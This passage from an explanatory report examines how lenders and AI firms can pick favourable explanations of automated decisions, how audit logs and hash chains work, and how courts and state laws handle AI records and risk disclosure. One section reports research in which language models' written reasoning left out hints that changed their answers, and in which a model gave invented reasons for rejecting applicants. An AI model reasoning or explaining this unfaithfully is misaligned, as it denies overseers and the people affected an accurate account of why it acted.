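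| Earns $60,000, no late payments, area rated 5 | −10 | −8 | 0 | −18 |

Both reference applicants score 15, and both explanations account for the 18 points she was short. But the main reason is her neighbourhood in the first comparison and her income in the second. The second explanation omits area risk because that reference applicant lives in an equally risky area, although the formula subtracted 15 points for it from both her score and the reference applicant's.

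The choice also matters when a lender compares applicants with a group's average, as the earlier example of residence and debt showed. If everyone in the group resembles one of these two people, area is the main reason only when more than about 71% resemble the first. *Do not explain without context* (2021) adds that comparing a customer with the whole population shows what moved her score away from the average, but comparing her with people who repaid their loans is more useful if she wants to know how to get a loan.

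In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for a rejection. They compared each rejected applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. Choosing the people most similar to the applicant, instead of choosing at random, changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the lender's model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison mattered much more than errors in the model. A real lender's figures could differ.

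### Sharing out a joint effect

In the loan formula, each factor adds or subtracts points regardless of the others. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the lender needs a rule for dividing their joint effect between them. A popular rule is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the gains from cooperation among players in a game.

The method starts with the reference applicant's details and replaces them with the real applicant's, one factor at a time, recording how much each replacement changes the score. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the changes for each factor. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) notes that this is the only additive method that meets four conditions, including that the contributions add up to the total change in score and that a factor that never changes the score gets zero. These conditions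 do not determine which reference applicant to use, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that this kind of choice can significantly change the results.

Shapley values can also leave out something the applicant needs to know. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit cards add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. Card use adds nothing if the method switches it before credit history and 4 points if it comes after, so card use gets the average, 2 points, as does credit history.

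A letter with room for two reasons would therefore name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor the letter names. If that figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose ranking factors by what each would change on its own, because that fails in other cases. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would assign no blame to either.

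*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at Wells Fargo, proposes using a version of this method to choose which reasons to give rejected applicants. The bank later applied for a patent.

### Telling the applicant what would have worked

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing responsibility, but the lender still has to choose which one to give. Each of these statements about the rejected applicant is true:

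- She would have passed if she had earned $76,000.
- She would have passed if she had earned $60,000 and made no late payments.
- She would have passed if she had made only one late payment and lived in an area rated 0.

Only the last explanation reveals that the lender counted her neighbourhood against her. Real models allow many more explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a standard set of German credit records with 20 facts about each person and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

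The first two statements also make it seem that the applicant could have avoided the rejection. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that such explanations can give people a false sense of control over a decision. A developer could then exploit that impression to shift responsibility onto them.

### Which explanation a worried lender would prefer

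American neighbourhoods are often segregated, so a rating of an applicant's area can stand in for her race. A lender worried about a discrimination claim would therefore prefer to compare her with the reference applicant from an equally risky area. Its letter could then give income and late payments as the reasons without mentioning the neighbourhood.

This would defeat one purpose of the letter. In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, lawmakers thought that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that lists a recent change of job and a short time living in the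 area as examples of such shortcomings.

The lender could still defend its choice. The official commentary gives two methods as examples, one of which is to compare an applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark. Both reference applicants in the loan example score exactly the pass mark. With only three factors, the lender could avoid the problem by naming them all. Real models use many more factors, and the CFPB advises in its commentary that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

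The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms in May 2025, along with its 2023 guidance on AI. The bureau withdrew 67 documents in all and said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Shanklin and colleagues point out that the April 2026 rule on discrimination also left in place the duty to give reasons, along with the ban on intentional discrimination. Lenders that use AI still have to give reasons but have less official help in deciding what that duty requires.

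The lender's legal risk depends partly on the type of loan. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, but claims based only on a practice's unequal effects remain possible against many mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws may allow them for other loans too. A mortgage lender therefore has more reason than a credit card company to omit the neighbourhood from its letter.

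Leaving the neighbourhood out of the letter could backfire if the applicant sued anyway. Her lawyers could obtain the formula in discovery, and an expert could show that it deducted 15 points because of where she lived. The letter might then look like concealment. A careful lawyer could advise the lender to list the neighbourhood as a reason in the letter, or to stop using it in the formula.

### Fairwashing and opposed parties

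A firm willing to mislead people has even more explanations to choose from. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean creating a false impression that a model is fair. They imagine a company facing a lawsuit over a biased model whose workings are hidden. The company answers with a short list of if-then rules that supposedly summarises how the model decides.

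Their program searched for lists that matched most of the model's decisions but showed less bias. In one test, a model used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among the people suing, the shares of men and women it placed in the high-income group differed by 13 percentage points. The best list agreed with the model for 91% of these people and had a gap of less than 6 points. In a second test, with a model that predicted reoffending, the list reduced the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model only 75% of the time.

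Explaining one decision at a time was easier. The program searched for rules to justify 2,634 individual decisions against women in the census data. For every decision, it found rules that reached the same result as the model and treated men and women equally among people with similar records.

Unlike these lists, the loan letters describe the formula correctly. A list that agrees with the model for 91% of people is wrong about the other 9%, which an examiner could in principle discover, though this may be difficult in practice. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading rules could also work for people outside the original group, and even for other models.

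Bordt and colleagues argued that the problem goes beyond dishonest firms. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects a rejected applicant to contest the decision wants an explanation she cannot use. The bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, comparison data and even model. In one of their tests on medical data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but the explanations could differ considerably even where the models agreed. Bordt and colleagues concluded that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, and that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests.

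*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns about how firms might use this freedom. In one invented example, a bank tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. It does not tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. In another, the maker of a self-driving car blames an accident on the state of the road and leaves out the car's slow brakes. The paper lists avoiding liability among the possible motives. None of this research identifies a firm that chose an explanation to avoid a lawsuit, but it shows that a firm could do so and would be hard to catch.

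An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the output. Testing for faithfulness does not fully solve the problem, because researchers measure it in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues show that three common measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model rejects anyone with either a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy scores well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone would have led to rejection. It scores badly on comprehensiveness, because removing the bankruptcy would not have changed the decision. A lender could therefore truthfully report whichever result it preferred.

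Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic than Bordt and colleagues because they think an explanation's purpose can rule out some of the options. A rejection letter has to explain why an applicant was refused rather than approved, so it makes more sense to compare the applicant with someone who narrowly passed than with an ideal customer.

### When the model writes its own reasons

A chatbot can explain an answer in plain English without a separate explanation method. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a direct record of how the model reached it.

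In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where the model's answer changed as a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The test also covered only influences that the researchers had planted.

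Language models can also give reasons that have no basis in the application. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave several small models pairs of real mortgage applications that differed in whether the property was in a mostly white or a minority neighbourhood. The applications contained no information about credit history, but one model, adapted for finance, blamed it in 52.6% of the applications placed in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of the matching applications in white ones. For Hispanic and white neighbourhoods in Illinois, the figures were 57.9% and 49.6%. A lender that copied this reason into a letter would break the rule on accuracy and unintentionally hide the neighbourhood's influence.

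Users often see even less than the model's written reasoning. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the full text and showed a model-written summary, giving competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic and Google have also shown summaries. A summary can omit information from the full reasoning. If a model mentions an influence 25% of the time and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, the user learns of it 20% of the time. There appear to be no published measurements of how much real summaries leave out.

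In the epilepsy case, the parents might find a summary of the model's reasoning in their daughter's account. The summary could help them decide what to ask for in court, but it would not establish why ChatGPT gave the advice. The full reasoning, if OpenAI kept it, would be better evidence, though still incomplete.

### Checks that narrow the choice

A lender has less freedom if it must choose its reference point before it knows who will apply. As the loan example shows, the rule would have to specify a group, such as everyone who scored within three points above the pass mark in the previous year, rather than just require someone near the pass mark. The lender could still pick a rule that tended to suit it, but it would have to use the same rule for every applicant, even when the result was awkward.

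Publishing the method would let outsiders notice other choices, such as how the lender groups its factors. In the first loan comparison, area risk contributes −9 points, income −5 and late payments −4. If the lender combined income and late payments into "financial position", the combined factor would also contribute −9, and area risk would no longer be the clear main reason. Some methods also use random sampling to save time, and Martens and colleagues warn that running such a method twice can produce different lists of important factors. A lender could repeat the calculation until it got a list it liked, unless it had to record the settings.

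Publishing the method could also help copycats and fraudsters. A lender could reduce this risk by giving the full method to a regulator and publishing only its main features.

Giving an outsider access to the model does more to limit the firm's choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can submit test cases no longer needs the firm's explanations. In the loan example, she could resubmit the application with an area rating of 2 instead of 5 and see the score rise from −3 to 6. The applicant would still fail, but the examiner would know that the neighbourhood mattered, whatever the letter said. She could repeat this for thousands of applications, as *Hidden in the Reasons* did with language models, to find out whether the lender treated some neighbourhoods worse.

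Examining a large system this way takes skilled staff and money, and Bordt and colleagues say more research is needed to establish which legal questions it can answer. The examination also doesn't replace the letter to a rejected applicant. Even if a regulator learns that a lender penalises certain neighbourhoods, the applicant still needs to know what to correct or contest in her own case.

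## What audit logs record, and who controls them

An examiner can resubmit a rejected loan application with a different area rating only if the lender has kept the application and the version of the model that scored it. A good audit log preserves both. The system writes the log as events happen, usually before anyone expects a lawsuit, so a firm has less opportunity to shape it than a letter or a report. But the firm designs the log and usually holds the only complete copy.

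### What a useful log contains

Logs matter most for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to reply to patients and manage their medication reminders. A woman with epilepsy writes that her tablets make her tired. The agent halves her reminders, and she misses doses and has a seizure. Her lawyer would want to see the agent's log.

| What the log holds | Invented entry | What a lawyer could check |
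|---|---|---|
| Input | Her message, the clinic's standing instructions and the part of her file that the agent read | Whether the agent had the information that she has epilepsy |
| Model version | The version released on 20 February | Whether that version repeats the mistake |
| Tool calls | Looked up her dose; cut reminders from two a day to one | What the agent did, whatever it told her |
| Output | "I've updated your reminders." | What she knew about the change |
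| Human approval | A nurse saw a one-line summary at 14:02:27 and approved it at 14:02:29 | Whether anyone had a real chance to catch the mistake |
| Time | 14:02:07 to 14:02:31 on 3 March | The order of events |

If the log is missing anything, the clinic or the developer can give an explanation that protects itself. Without the standing instructions, each can blame the other. The clinic can also truthfully report that a nurse approved the change and, if the log has no times, leave out that she took two seconds.

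Even a complete log doesn't establish why the agent halved the reminders, since a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its decision. But an expert could run the same input through the same version 200 times and count how often the agent halves the reminders.

### How outsiders can detect a later edit

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code that serves as its fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

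In a toy version, the entries are the numbers 40, 17 and 25. Each fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits. The first fingerprint is 40. Someone later changes the second entry from 17 to 18.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 17, later changed to 18 | 37 | 38 |
| 25 | 36 | 39 |

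Anyone who wrote down the original final fingerprint, 36, can tell that the log has changed. The toy version would be easy to cheat because many different logs end in 36. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and no one has published a practical way to find two records that share one.

The chain is little use if the firm keeps all of it, because an employee who edits an entry can recompute every later fingerprint. The firm therefore has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer. If it does so every hour, it can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last deposit. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, so the firm risks neither trade secrets nor its users' privacy. Storing a full copy outside the firm protects more, because the copy survives if the original disappears, but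 it also gives more people access to private conversations.

Neither method can detect an event that the software never logged. If the engineers left out human approvals, the chain will still be intact without them.

### The European duty to keep logs

A firm with a tamper-evident log still chooses what to record, how long to keep the records and who may read them. The EU's AI Act limits these choices for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Regulators can demand access to the provider's logs.

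These duties have not started because the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026 and that it took effect three days later. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The EU delayed the rules to give companies time to obtain technical standards before the rules applied.

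Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a lender's model falls under the 2027 date. AI in many medical devices falls under the 2028 date. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about epilepsy drugs often falls under neither date.

The Act is also vague about what logs must contain. It lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other providers have more freedom to decide which events to log.

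An injured person in the EU generally has three years to bring a product-liability claim, but a firm could lawfully delete its logs after six months. A family may need most of a year to find out that a chatbot was involved. If the firm has deleted the log by then, the revised Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect would not help the family, because it applies only to evidence that a firm still has.

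### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The longest dispute over AI logs arose in copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles, which only OpenAI's conversation records can show. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI keeps these records in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage.

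In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, 2025). The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang refused, as did District Judge Sidney Stein, who thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they are infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended in September 2025.

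The order mainly reduced the privacy of people with no connection to the case. If a user deleted a conversation about her seizures, OpenAI had to keep it, even though her reason for deleting it probably had nothing to do with newspaper articles.

The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the 20 million were unrelated to the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe, which would leave fewer than 2,000. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, because conversations that copy none of the publishers' work can still bear on whether OpenAI's use was fair.

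Stein upheld her order in January 2026. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of billions of conversations, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order limited who could read the sample. He also thought users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

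OpenAI's first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions that month. In March she ordered the company to hand over another 88 million logs, created before it installed a filter to prevent the repetition of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

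In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the suit began and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that more than a million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared while the preservation order was in force, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. They say this left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched news articles from the web, the kind most useful to their case.

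The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs when it had already done so. They say OpenAI searched its developer service's logs for the examples in the Times's complaint soon after the newspaper sued. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case. There appears to be no public ruling on the motion. The dispute still shows how much outsiders depend on a firm that controls its own logs, since the publishers had to rely on OpenAI to tell them what it held, what it could search and what a search would cost.

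Wang refused, however, to make the Times produce records of its own staff's use of AI (Susskind, 2026, *Discoverability of AI Data*). The newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, which Wang estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. She found the entries irrelevant to the main issue and the burden of reviewing them disproportionate.

In lawsuits over deaths, the parties argue over excerpts from one person's conversations. Adam Raine's parents found his chats on his phone and quoted them in their complaint. OpenAI responded that they had quoted selectively, and filed fuller transcripts under seal. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself in Connecticut in 2025, alleges that OpenAI refused to give it the son's full conversations with ChatGPT. Some of those conversations are public only because he posted videos of them. A family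 with its own copy can check the company's version against it, but the Adams estate has to ask OpenAI for the full conversations.

### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Cars have produced detailed logs for longer than chatbots have, and one crash led to a well-documented dispute over who had the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. When he bent down to look for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

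After a crash, a Tesla normally bundles its camera and sensor data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can turn it into a video of what the car detected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), when the plaintiffs asked for this data in 2023, Tesla handed over video from the forward camera and some logs but said the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla had searched its servers for two identifiers linked to the car and found neither.

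In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found the data within minutes. The car had marked the data for deletion. He also found proof that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later accepted that it had held the data all along.

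The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. An Autopilot manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but not dishonest. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld data or tried to destroy it. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

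After the video's release, neither side could invent what the cameras had detected, but each could still choose which parts of the recovered data to stress. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, or 91 feet a second, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla told the jury that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

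In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits the punitive award to three times its own share of the compensation, which would cut the total from $243 million to $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million, or $387 million, which would leave the punitive award unchanged.

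Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

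Nobody can say how much the missing data contributed to the award. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact" on the verdict, while Tesla's lawyers called it an "irrelevant issue" when they asked for a new trial. If it did affect the verdict, the jury's reaction cost Tesla far more than the judge's sanction did.

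### Why a firm may prefer to delete early

American judges can severely penalize firms that destroy or withhold evidence, but mainly once a lawsuit is expected. If a firm disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37(b) of the federal civil rules lets the judge treat disputed facts as proved, bar some of the firm's evidence, hold the firm in contempt or decide the whole case against it. In Florida, Bloom explained that courts usually reserve the harshest of these penalties for deliberate disobedience that has damaged the other side's case, when milder penalties would not work.

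Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a firm should have preserved but lost through a lack of reasonable care. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm. Harsher measures, such as telling jurors to presume the lost records were unfavourable to the firm, require proof of intent. A federal court in California imposed a harsher measure in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, a dispute over self-driving technology. It struck out the defence of defendants who had, among other things, left on a setting that deleted emails after 90 days.

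The same 90-day setting would normally have been lawful if nobody had expected a suit, so a firm that fears its logs would hurt it in court does best to delete them early and routinely. Suppose a chatbot company expects 100 suits. Its logs would add $1 million to its costs in each of 60 suits and save it $500,000 in each of the other 40, so keeping them would cost $40 million overall. Deleting them on a fixed schedule before anyone complains costs nothing in court. The company would gain by keeping the logs only if not having them cost it more than $400,000 per suit on average.

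This calculation is harder to act on once suits have begun. A company that already faces claims over medical advice can expect more of them, so it can't safely keep deleting the relevant conversations. It also needs logs to fix faults and detect misuse, which limits how little it can record. Logs probably do restrain what firms say after an accident, but mainly when the firm had an operational reason to create them and someone else kept a copy or acted quickly enough to preserve one.

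No study appears to have measured whether legal risk leads AI firms to log less. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Greentheonly, who says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a similar wreck today. Tesla may have done this to stop other hackers, and litigants could still obtain the company's own copy through discovery.

Privacy makes the motive for deletion especially hard to judge, because a short retention period protects users as well as the firm. One check is whether the firm also gives up the data itself. The News Plaintiffs allege that while OpenAI was deleting logs and citing user privacy, it held 78 million conversations that it had already stripped of identifying details. OpenAI says these are copies drawn from the same body of conversations as the sample of 20 million. If a firm keeps anonymised conversations for its own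 research, privacy alone does not explain why it can't keep them for a court.

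## Disclosure rules and liability shields for AI developers

A developer can often delete its logs before anyone sues because no rule requires it to keep them. Legislatures can require developers to publish risk reports and keep the supporting material. They can also offer a liability shield, a rule that frees a firm from some claims if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing a report. Under either approach, a firm may warn of a real danger or write several pages of general cautions that a lawyer can cite later. Companies that sell shares to the American public have been subject to both kinds of rule for decades, and researchers have compared their disclosures.

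### Risk warnings under securities law

Shareholders often sue when a company makes an optimistic forecast and its share price then falls. In 1995 Congress gave companies a legal incentive to warn investors by protecting forecasts from such suits if they came with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Judges have refused this protection when the warnings were cursory, hard to understand or not updated as the risks changed. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, made warning investors a duty for most public companies by requiring a section on risks in their annual reports.

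*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) used annual reports from 1996 to 2010 to compare 181 companies that had a high estimated risk of a shareholder suit in at least one year with 112 whose estimated risk stayed low while risk disclosure was voluntary. In the high-risk group, the median risk section grew from 265 words to 6,602. In the low-risk group, the median never exceeded 600 words until the SEC required a risk section. It then rose sharply, but was usually still less than half the high-risk group's median.

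Nelson and Pritchard measured how much each company copied from the year before by breaking the text into overlapping three-word sequences. They divided the number of sequences that appeared in both years by the number that appeared in either. If a company writes "Our chatbot may give bad medical advice" one year and "Our chatbot may give bad legal advice" the next, each sentence has five sequences. The sentences share three sequences and contain seven different ones in total, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Identical texts score 1, and risk sections from two different companies typically score about 0.02.

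The median score was 0.61 for companies at high risk of lawsuits and 0.77 for the others. If the text stayed the same length, they carried over about 76% and 87% of their sequences, respectively. The high-risk companies therefore updated their warnings more, though they still copied most of them. They also wrote in more readable language while warnings were voluntary. Once the SEC required warnings from all companies, the differences in copying and readability largely disappeared.

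These results support the view that liability leads companies to disclose risks, but they come from comparing different kinds of company. The high-risk companies were larger and growing faster, and statistical controls may not remove every such difference. When a company's own legal risk rose, Nelson and Pritchard found that its risk section became longer, but they found no sign that it copied less or became easier to read. When the risk fell, companies did not remove warnings. None of the three measures shows directly whether a warning names a specific danger, since a company can write new, readable text that is still vague.

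In the voluntary period, the warnings of high-risk companies did contain some information. Those companies whose risk sections were longer than their other characteristics predicted tended to have more volatile share prices the following year. Low-risk companies showed no such pattern, and their warnings gave investors little information until the SEC intervened.

Nelson and Pritchard also review research with the opposite result. Companies gave investors less information immediately after being sued, and American companies issued fewer forecasts than companies in Canada, where shareholder suits are less common. Both results can be right because suits over false statements can lead firms to disclose less, while suits over missing information can lead them to disclose more, as an American Accounting Association article on a newer study explains.

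A liability shield can also encourage firms to disclose more. A study summarised by HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong, found that companies that had not previously published risk warnings became more willing to discuss their future plans once the SEC required such warnings. This is probably because the warnings protected their forecasts from liability. But the extra information was about products, markets and earnings, which companies usually like to discuss.

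Anthropic faced these rules in 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The 1995 protection does not cover a company's first public offering, and investors can sue the company if the filing leaves out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to list every risk they can think of. Because the list is for investors, however, it covers risks that could cost the company money. A normal entry would be "Our models may produce harmful outputs, which could lead to lawsuits."

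Even a general warning can create liability if the danger has already caused harm. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook shareholders pursue a claim that the company had misled them by warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Under that ruling, a company that knows its chatbot has injured people takes a legal risk if it warns only that the chatbot "may" injure people.

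The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has suggested a new safe harbour that would let companies write shorter risk sections. There was no formal proposal when Mondaq described the idea.

### Three state laws on catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require AI developers to report on risk. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put the summary in a system card.

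| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
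| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois acted although the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. Congress could still override all three laws.

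The laws differ slightly in how much detail they require. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as testing thresholds and security, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the three laws sets a minimum number of tests or a format for reporting the results, so a developer can comply with either a precise summary or a vague one.

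They also cover only the largest dangers. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Dangerous advice to one person with epilepsy doesn't meet this definition, so the engineer's 200 conversations would not have to appear in any report. If the company made false claims about its medical advice, the state would have to rely on ordinary consumer law, as the eight states suing OpenAI do.

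Officials learn more from incident reports than the public does, because all three states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. The developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If it later learns more, it may amend its report but does not have to.

### Whether the reports can hurt a developer in court

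Only the attorney general can seek the penalties in the table, and a victim cannot sue a developer just for breaking one of these reporting rules. But SB 53 and SB 315 leave existing legal claims intact, and neither makes a developer's reports inadmissible or privileged. A family suing for negligence could read a published report to the jury. An exemption from public-records laws stops a journalist from requesting an incident report from the state, but the family can still ask the developer for a copy in discovery.

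The laws also help plaintiffs by requiring developers to keep more records. A developer may redact trade secrets and certain security details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, rather than delete it on a 90-day schedule. If these rules had covered the redacted METR study of Anthropic, a later plaintiff could have been sure that the missing figures still existed.

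All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the legislature added this exception before it passed SB 53. The exception encourages candour by protecting honest mistakes. It could also protect a developer that reports finding no evidence of a danger after only a brief search, though a court might find the statement unreasonable.

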